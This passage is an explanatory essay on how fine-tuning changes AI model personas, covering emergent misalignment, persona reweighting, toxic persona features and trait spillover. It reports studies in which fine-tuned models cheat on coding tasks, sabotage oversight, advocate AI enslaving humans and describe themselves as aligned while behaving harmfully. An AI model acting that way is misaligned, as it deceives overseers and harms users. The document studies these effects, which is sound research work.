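5. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of these numbers that vary most across roles.

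Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The leading component separates roles that resemble the default assistant, such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant, from roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan. Its composition was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lies only 3% of the total range from one end of this component, and closer to the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the assistant's average activations and the average over the roles. This axis points in much the same direction as the leading component.

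They repeated the procedure with 240 traits in place of roles, and the leading component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Conscientiousness and calm therefore go together across the characters in these models, as they do across people, though they don't go together over a typical manager's working day.

Lu and colleagues also moved activations along the axis while the models were answering. Pushing them away from the assistant's end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. Movement along the axis therefore changes behaviour, in addition to summarising how roles differ. Psychologists have no comparable test for a factor found by comparing people.

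The axis probably originates before post-training. In Gemma, the only model whose base version could also be examined, the components were nearly identical in the base and finished versions. But both versions had processed the same answers, written by the finished model, so some similarity was to be expected.

The components also depend on the list of roles, in which every role has equal weight, whether it is a leviathan or a consultant. They describe how the listed characters differ, but not how common such characters are in the training text or how likely the model is to play them.

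### What reweighting implies

The persona view leads to a precise prediction if training changes only how probable each persona is. *R²A* (2026) expresses a model's behaviour as a mixture over personas. With a limited number of personas, the probability that the model gives response $y$ to input $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(y\mid x)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of persona $k$ and $P_k(y\mid x)$ the probability that this persona would give the response. The weights add up to 1. Strictly, they depend on the conversation as well, but the calculation is simpler with fixed ones.

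Suppose a developer trains the model to give response $y$. If training works like the updating of beliefs on new evidence, each weight is multiplied by how well its persona predicted the response, and then rescaled so that the weights again add up to 1:

$$w_k'=\frac{w_k\,P_k(y\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(y\mid x)}$$

Take an invented model with three personas, and train it on one sample of insecure code.

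| Persona | Weight before | Rate of insecure code | Weight × rate | Weight after | Rate of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Careless programmer | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Malicious programmer | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The products add up to 0.060, and dividing each by this total gives the new weights. The expected rate of hostility was 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.029. With the new weights, it is 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.263, about nine times as high, although the sample contained no hostility and none of the personas changed. This is how the persona view explains emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code.

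The same result holds for any two behaviours. Let $c_k$ be persona $k$'s rate of the trained behaviour and $h_k$ its rate of some other behaviour. If $E$ and $\operatorname{Cov}$ are the mean and covariance across personas, using the weights before training, the expected rate of the other behaviour changes by

$$\frac{E[c\,h]}{E[c]}-E[h]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c,h)}{E[c]}$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.014 and the mean rate of insecure code is 0.060, which gives the increase of 0.234. The side effect has the same sign as the correlation across personas and is zero if the two behaviours are uncorrelated.

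If we learn that a stranger lies, we may reasonably expect him to be less kind, because the two traits are correlated across people. But persuading a friend to lie need not make her less kind. A model that only reweights its personas changes in the way our expectations of the stranger do. The between-person correlation would then be the right way to predict how that model's traits change together, even though it predicts changes within one person poorly.

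The formula describes a single sample. A second sample of insecure code would raise expected hostility to 0.56, and many more would bring it close to 0.80, the malicious programmer's rate. Longer training increasingly favours the persona that predicts the data best, and the correlation across the other personas matters less. If only 30% of the samples were insecure, the careless programmer would predict them best, and hostility would end up near 0.05.

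The prediction also depends on how common each persona is at the start. A reader of Marks and colleagues objected that most people who write insecure code are badly trained, not malicious, so the theory could just as easily have predicted that the model would stay friendly. One of them replied that the training examples looked egregious, with security holes inserted for no apparent reason. Both points fit the formula. If the malicious programmer had a weight of 0.001 and the careless one 0.099, the first sample would raise hostility only from 0.015 to 0.049. But each sample would triple the malicious programmer's weight relative to the careless one's, and after five samples the malicious programmer would be more probable. If both were equally likely to write such code, their relative weights would never change. The objection is therefore strong only if the code looks careless rather than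 deliberate. Anyone who wants to test the theory should estimate these rates before training the model.

The derivation also assumes that the personas stay fixed. Marks and colleagues think that strictly equating fine-tuning with this kind of updating goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Training can create combinations of traits that were rare or absent in the original text. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, researchers trained models on stories in which helpful people start talking about bees when told not to do something, and the assistant picked up the same habit.

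### Whether characters vary as people do

Using human data to predict side effects also requires assuming that traits covary across characters in text as they do across real people. If honest people are only slightly kinder than dishonest ones, but honest characters are much kinder than dishonest ones, predictions from human studies will underestimate how much a loss of honesty also reduces kindness.

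There are good reasons to expect some resemblance. Real people wrote much of the text, often about themselves or people they knew. A base model learns by predicting text, so if honest writers tend to write more kindly, a model that captures this pattern will predict their words better.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real people and had the models answer Big Five questionnaires as those people. On one questionnaire, the items grouped into the usual five traits in every condition for one model, and at least partly in most conditions for the others. But the strength of the links between items and traits never fully matched the human data. The links differed significantly for more than half of the items and were often stronger in the simulated people.

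Simulated people can also be too consistent over time. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026), four daily states had an ICC of about 0.75, and the within-person correlation was only 0.02 to 0.03. By comparison, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports an ICC of about 0.27 for psychological expression in real people's writing. However, the two studies measured different things, and simulated exhaustion, fatigue and flow had lower ICCs, from 0.34 to 0.48. Overall, the simulated characters still seem somewhat simpler than people.

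Fiction probably contributes to this, because heroes and villains tend to be good or bad in several ways at once. Suppose honesty and kindness correlate at 0.25 among realistic characters. If one character in ten is a pure hero or villain, split equally between heroes two standard deviations above average on both traits and villains two below, the overall correlation rises to 0.48. Stories about robots and other AI systems add characters with no human counterpart, and these may have a disproportionate influence because an assistant is also an AI. Prolific writers also count for more than people who rarely write, whereas each person counts once in a survey.

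The formula uses the weights that characters have when fine-tuning begins, and post-training changes those weights. Suppose honesty and kindness follow bell curves and correlate at 0.25 across all characters, and post-training keeps only the tenth with the highest sum of the two. The correlation among the remaining characters is −0.56, because a character with only moderate honesty needs exceptional kindness to qualify. Fine-tuning that slightly reduced the resulting assistant's honesty would then make it kinder. In practice, post-training probably leaves the other characters with small weights instead of removing them. Data that fit a dishonest and unkind character much better than any of the selected characters could bring that character back, and kindness would then fall together with honesty.

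## Training experiments on a single model

Because copies of a language model start out identical, researchers can train them differently and compare the results. Suppose they train one copy to be less honest and a control copy on harmless data of a similar kind. If $y_k$ is the score on some other trait $k$, such as kindness, its total change is

$$y_k^{\text{trained}}-y_k^{\text{original}}=\left(y_k^{\text{trained}}-y_k^{\text{control}}\right)+\left(y_k^{\text{control}}-y_k^{\text{original}}\right)$$

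The first bracket is the effect specific to training on dishonesty, and the second is the drift that any similar training would have caused. No human study can separate the two in one individual. Spillover is researchers' term for a change in a trait that training did not target. How much spillover to expect depends partly on what fine-tuning does to a model.

### Three readings of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning might change one disposition and leave the rest of the model's character intact, as when an employer pays a clerk to deceive customers and she is otherwise the same person. It might instead replace the whole character, as if a stranger had taken the clerk's place, or bring out another character the model could already produce, like an actor playing a different part from his repertoire. These three readings lead to different expectations.

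| | Same individual, changed | Different individual | Another persona, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Follow the causal links between the model's own dispositions | Follow the details of the training data | Follow the correlations across personas the model already had |
| Reversal | Takes about as much training as the change did | Means rebuilding the old character | Is quick, because the old persona is still available |
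| Self-description | Can lag behind behaviour, like an outdated self-image | Matches behaviour only if the training taught it to | Fits the new persona |
| Other personas | Mostly survive | May be damaged or lost | Survive, but with different probabilities |

Only the third reading has a formula, the reweighting of personas described in the previous section. The other two are less precise, so a defender could stretch them to fit many results. Self-description is also a weaker test than it looks, because a dishonest persona might lie about itself.

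### Emergent misalignment

The best-known experiments of this kind began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes produced arguments that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

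In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on the same data and trained a control copy of each on secure code. They asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o rate the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Original | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
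| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The control copies matter most for the Qwen models. Qwen3 lost 32 points after training on insecure code and 11 after training on secure code, so only 21 points of the loss can be attributed to the security holes.

An average score doesn't show how often a model misbehaves. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four smaller open models gave clearly misaligned answers after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The rate was between 17% and 35%, depending on the model and the topic. Copies trained on good advice gave such answers at most 0.4% of the time. Most answers from the misaligned models were therefore acceptable, or at worst incoherent.

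Emergent misalignment can occur without training on code, or even on examples to imitate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4o with bad advice on eight subjects, including car maintenance and mathematics. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they suspect that training activates something the model had already learned. However, when they trained a model in a way that led it to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

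Psychologists don't seem to have measured whether programmers who write insecure code are more hostile than others, so there is no measured human correlation to compare with these results. Any such correlation would surely be too small to explain why a model recommends robbing a bank after training on bad advice about cars. On the persona reading, the relevant correlation is across characters, between giving bad advice to people who trust them and being hostile in other ways, and it could be much larger.

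### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and often to a recognisable concept. The search had four steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the average activity of each of 2.1 million features.
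2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether it made the model misbehave, and subtracted it from the misaligned models to see whether they improved. This is called steering.
4. They read the texts that activated the most effective features most strongly.

Ten features passed the test in both directions. The most effective one, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. In their written reasoning, some of the reasoning models the team had trained on bad answers also referred to another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

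The feature could steer the original model, so it must have existed before the fine-tuning. This supports the third reading over the second. Steering can't show that fine-tuning works only through this feature, though, because there may be several ways to produce the same behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for "uncensored" or "evil" assistants raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with the 35% that fine-tuning had produced. Steering other features brought misaligned models back to about 1%. Features chosen at random had almost no effect, so disturbing a model's activations isn't enough to explain these results. But the features that fine-tuning had changed most weren't the ones that steered best. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features also produced different kinds of misbehaviour, from declarations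 of world domination to lectures on how men and women should behave, so a single villainous persona is too simple an explanation.

### Reversal with a few hundred examples

Wang and colleagues also found that 200 harmless examples were enough to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Harmless data worked even when it was unrelated to the original topic. The dataset that created the misalignment had 6,000 examples, although the model may not have needed them all.

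Such a quick reversal is hard to explain if fine-tuning had destroyed the old assistant and built a new one, but reweighting predicts it. In the previous section's invented model with three programmers, one sample of secure code would lower the expected rate of hostility from 0.26 to 0.07. A changed individual might also recover quickly, as someone who returns to a familiar routine does, so speed alone isn't enough to tell whether the first or third reading is correct.

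A good score on 44 questions also doesn't prove that the model has returned to its earlier state. The harmful persona could still be weakly present and reappear in conversations the test didn't cover. Wang and colleagues measured how the retrained model behaves, and the same behaviour can come from different weights.

### Stories about villains

If fine-tuning selects personas that the model learned from text, that text should contain them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. The documents were a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers haven't disclosed. They found many stories about villains, domination and machines that harm people.

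However, training on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues had a language model turn the same content into questions and answers, and training on those did cause misalignment, even in other models.

This need not be a problem for the third reading. A story about a villain is evidence about a character in the story, just as a novelist who writes a convincing murderer gives us no reason to think he is a murderer. But a harmful reply to a user's question is evidence about the assistant. Reweighting should therefore depend on who is speaking as well as on what is said.

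Vetter and colleagues also suggest that something in the phrasing of machine-written text may matter. Their comparison changed both the format and the author, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Wang and colleagues' tests with human-written data don't settle the question either, because those models became broadly misaligned only if the fine-tuned version was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A better test would use harmful answers written by people in the same question-and-answer format.

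### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

A model that has switched to a malicious persona should describe itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026). They trained six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful data, then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also asked 350 sensitive questions ten times each and counted how many received at least one harmful answer.

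| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

All six models behaved badly. The first three described themselves as misaligned, but the other three described themselves as similar to the aligned system every time. The two groups also differed when the models had to pick out their own answer from a pair. The finance model correctly identified 99% of its most harmful answers. The insecure-code model identified 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its most harmful ones.

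The percentages in the last column make the behaviour look more constant than it was. If every question carried the same risk, a model with a 10% chance of answering harmfully on each attempt would give at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% of the questions, and a model with a 22% chance would do so on 92%. A model's disposition is a distribution, as a person's states are, so a single answer is little evidence of it.

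The third reading can fit both outcomes if some training data select a proud villain and others a villain who hides his intentions, but this explanation was made after the fact and predicted neither outcome. Subtly harmful legal advice does sound like the work of someone who conceals the harm. However, Weckauff and colleagues note that the persona theory doesn't specify how coherent the selected persona will be.

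The first reading explains the split more easily, because people's self-image often differs from their conduct. Weckauff and colleagues' preliminary analysis of the activations also favours this reading. In every model, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment, so one could change without the other. However, the separation wasn't complete. On a broader set of questions, the three models that called themselves aligned rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), compared with 0.04 for the original.

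These results also show that questionnaires can underestimate spillover. A researcher who trained a model on bad legal advice and then gave it a questionnaire about its character would find much less change than had occurred.

### Whether other personas survive

Strict reweighting leaves each persona unchanged. Costa and Vicente think emergent misalignment also damages the model's ability to keep personas apart, and they call this damage persona-model collapse. They asked each version of their four models to play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality as each character, ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

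After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's answers moved towards the ends of the scale. The original model chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers, compared with 48% after training on secure code (the control) and 73% after training on insecure code. The contrast with the control was clearer on a Big Five questionnaire, where the share of extreme answers was 30% originally, 27% after secure code and 60% after insecure code.

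The characters also became less consistent. On the Big Five questionnaire, the typical spread among one character's ten answers to the same question was about 4.3 times as large after fine-tuning on insecure code as in the original GPT-4o, and 2.3 times as large after fine-tuning on secure code. Much of the increase therefore comes from fine-tuning in general.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain the results. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4o also answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple task with the same answer format.

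Reweighting could still produce some of this pattern. Suppose the model, when told to play a shy accountant, sometimes plays him sincerely and answers 3, and sometimes plays him mockingly and answers 5. If training makes the mocking version more likely, the answers will become more extreme and less consistent, even though neither version has changed.

Evidence from inside the model is harder to explain away. Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3 1,000 descriptions of characters, recorded its activations for each, and measured how many directions the differences between characters effectively used. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, the measure is

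$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Variance spread evenly over ten directions gives a value of 10. If one direction accounts for half of the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, the value falls to 3.6. The value was lower after training on insecure code than in the original model or the control, most clearly in the last layers. The characters therefore differed from one another in fewer ways. This result counts against pure selection, but it comes from one model, with a single training run on each kind of code.

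### Moving one trait at a time

Bad advice and insecure code each combine several faults, such as carelessness, dishonesty and indifference to harm, but to learn how traits are linked, researchers need to change one trait and measure the others. They can do this with persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher averages a model's activations while it displays a trait such as malice, then subtracts its average activations without the trait. Steering the model along the resulting direction strengthens or weakens the trait.

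The angles between such directions can be used to predict how much changing one trait will change another. If the directions for honesty and kindness each have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6, pushing the activations one unit towards honesty also moves them 0.6 units towards kindness, though the model's behaviour may not change in proportion.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 385 traits in Qwen 2.5-7B and correlated every pair. The resulting table correlated at 0.77 with one based on millions of human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. In the human table, two traits correlate if the same characters score high on both. Part of the agreement came from the method, since the model had been playing named characters from the same collection. On a smaller set of 220 traits, leaving out the names reduced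 the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64.

That still closely matches the correlations across characters, which matter on the persona reading but may be stronger than those across real people. But Geng and colleagues didn't train the model, so their table contains predictions of spillover, not measurements.

*Persona Cartography* (2026) trained adapters, small sets of added weight changes, to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits in six models from three families. Applying an adapter more strongly generally moved its trait further, and combining two adapters produced roughly the sum of their separate effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than any other, but no trait was completely independent of the rest.

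The training instructions called for a model that was, for example, highly extraverted but did not vary on the other four traits, so the modest spillover is partly a result of the design. Additive effects also don't favour any of the three readings, because small changes add up in almost any smooth system.

A control adapter trained to leave all five traits unchanged altered how often Llama wrongly apologised after a user's mistaken objection almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. The agreeable copy's difference from the original model on this measure was therefore mostly drift from training, and comparing only those two models would have wrongly attributed it to agreeableness.

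Some of the spillover also differed from what the trait names suggest. Lowering agreeableness made Llama more willing to carry out harmful requests, even though the definition of agreeableness in the training instructions included compliance. The definition also included altruism, and the loss of altruism may have had a larger effect.

### Comparisons with human correlations

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made one of the few direct comparisons between trained models and people. They used 846,304 Facebook posts, whose writers had Big Five scores, to generate 100,000 dialogues that each express a high or low level of one trait. Then they trained Llama 3 models on the dialogues. On a scale from 1 to 5, the larger model averaged 3.8 across the five traits before training. After training, it averaged 5.0 when told to be high on a trait and 1.3 when told to be low. Correlations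 between the traits matched those in human questionnaire data better in the trained models than in models that were only given instructions.

However, the human pattern could have entered through the data. Li and colleagues defined high agreeableness as the top third of authors. In a bell curve, the top third averages 1.09 standard deviations above the mean. If agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at 0.32, as in the large German study of trait change, these authors will also average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness. A model that learns to write like them learns some conscientiousness too, even if nothing inside it connects the two traits. Li and colleagues copied a difference between people into a model, whereas *Persona Cartography* tried to keep such differences out, so the amount of spillover depends on the intervention.

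*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tests ways to predict spillover from targeted traits to others. The researchers used instructions or fine-tuning to bring out various traits in several models, then measured the traits they hadn't targeted. The correlations among traits partly resembled those among related traits in people. But the best predictor of one model's spillover was the spillover in other models given the same method and data, so a developer would learn more from a trial run on another model than from human correlations.

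Instructions and fine-tuning produced similar patterns of spillover, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Instructions don't change a model's weights, so they can only bring out behaviour the model can already produce. The similarity suggests that fine-tuning also works partly by bringing out existing behaviour, which favours the third reading.

Training on nothing in particular, however, made one model, Qwen3.5-9B, drift towards its base model, and this drift predicted the spillover from fine-tuning equally well. Drift alone had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the spillover, so about a third of the variation in the rankings would have been predictable without knowing which trait the researchers had targeted. Any resemblance to human correlations needs to be checked against this shared component before anyone treats it as a link between particular traits. The drift also fits reweighting, since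 it would restore some of the probability that other characters had before the model was trained as an assistant.

### Training on beneficial traits

If the effects of narrow harmful training can spread, those of good training might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a control copy on only the usual data, with the same amount of computation.

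The trained copy did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and related behaviour, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the copy did significantly worse on three. In a narrower version of the experiment, where the special conversations were all about health, the trained copy still did better on 17 of 19 tests, by an average of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

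Rewarding the beneficial traits improved scores on seven of the ten tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues checked. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, no score improved significantly, so the conversations themselves didn't cause the improvement.

People don't take these tests, so there is no human correlation to compare with the results, but there is one across models. In a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.11. Someone who knew only that figure would have expected little spillover, so differences between models poorly predicted what training would do to one of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the training was "fat-handed" in that it rewarded 15 traits together, and several of them, such as truthfulness, overlap with what the tests measure. The results are therefore clearer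 evidence that good behaviour spreads from one subject to another than that one trait changes another.

The team also tried to undo the training by teaching the model to give bad medical advice. The table compares the loss in the trained model with that in a version from before any of this reinforcement learning. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Loss in the earlier version | Loss after training on beneficial traits |
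|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both versions learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to the trained model's other behaviour. Reweighting can explain this if the beneficial training had made a good persona so probable that the medical data favoured an incompetent but well-meaning adviser over a malicious one. A person of firm character who picks up one bad habit would show the same pattern. Jagadeesh and colleagues also point out that the earlier version had received none of the reinforcement learning, so the ordinary part of that training may explain some of the resistance.

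### Effects that appear only in certain contexts

All these comparisons depend on the conditions under which researchers test the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports personality tests on a model that had learned an invented word. The model scored low on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism without the word in its instructions, but near the top of the scale on all three with it. Adding the word also lowered agreeableness and conscientiousness, raised extraversion and neuroticism, and hardly changed openness.

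Most of these changes match the correlations across people. The exception is the rise in extraversion, which doesn't fit a general shift from good traits to bad ones, although extraversion and narcissism do tend to go together in people. A proper comparison would need the human correlation of each Big Five trait with each of the three dark traits, measured on the same questionnaire.

The effect would barely show in an average over conversations. Suppose a model gives the narcissistic answer 5% of the time without the word and 95% of the time with it. If one conversation in a thousand contains the word, the model's overall rate is 5.1%. Like the boys at summer camp, such a model has an if-then pattern that can't be seen in a general score. Retraining on harmless examples might also leave the pattern intact if none of them contains the word.

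Context-dependent effects are hard to reconcile with the second reading, because the same weights produce both the ordinary assistant and the dark character. Selection explains these effects well if it happens anew in each conversation, with fine-tuning setting the starting probabilities and the conversation adjusting them. A changed individual with strong if-then patterns also explains them well, so the first and third readings are hard to tell apart here.

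The first and third readings still imply that developers should use different evidence to predict side effects. On the third reading, a developer should study how traits correlate across the characters a model can play. The toxic persona feature, the quick reversal and the resemblance between instructions and fine-tuning all support this approach. On the first reading, the developer should study how the model's own dispositions affect one another. The models that deny their harmful behaviour show why correlations across coherent characters aren't enough. The loss of variety among personas fits neither reading well. It is the best evidence for the second reading, on which fine-tuning sometimes creates something that wasn't there before.
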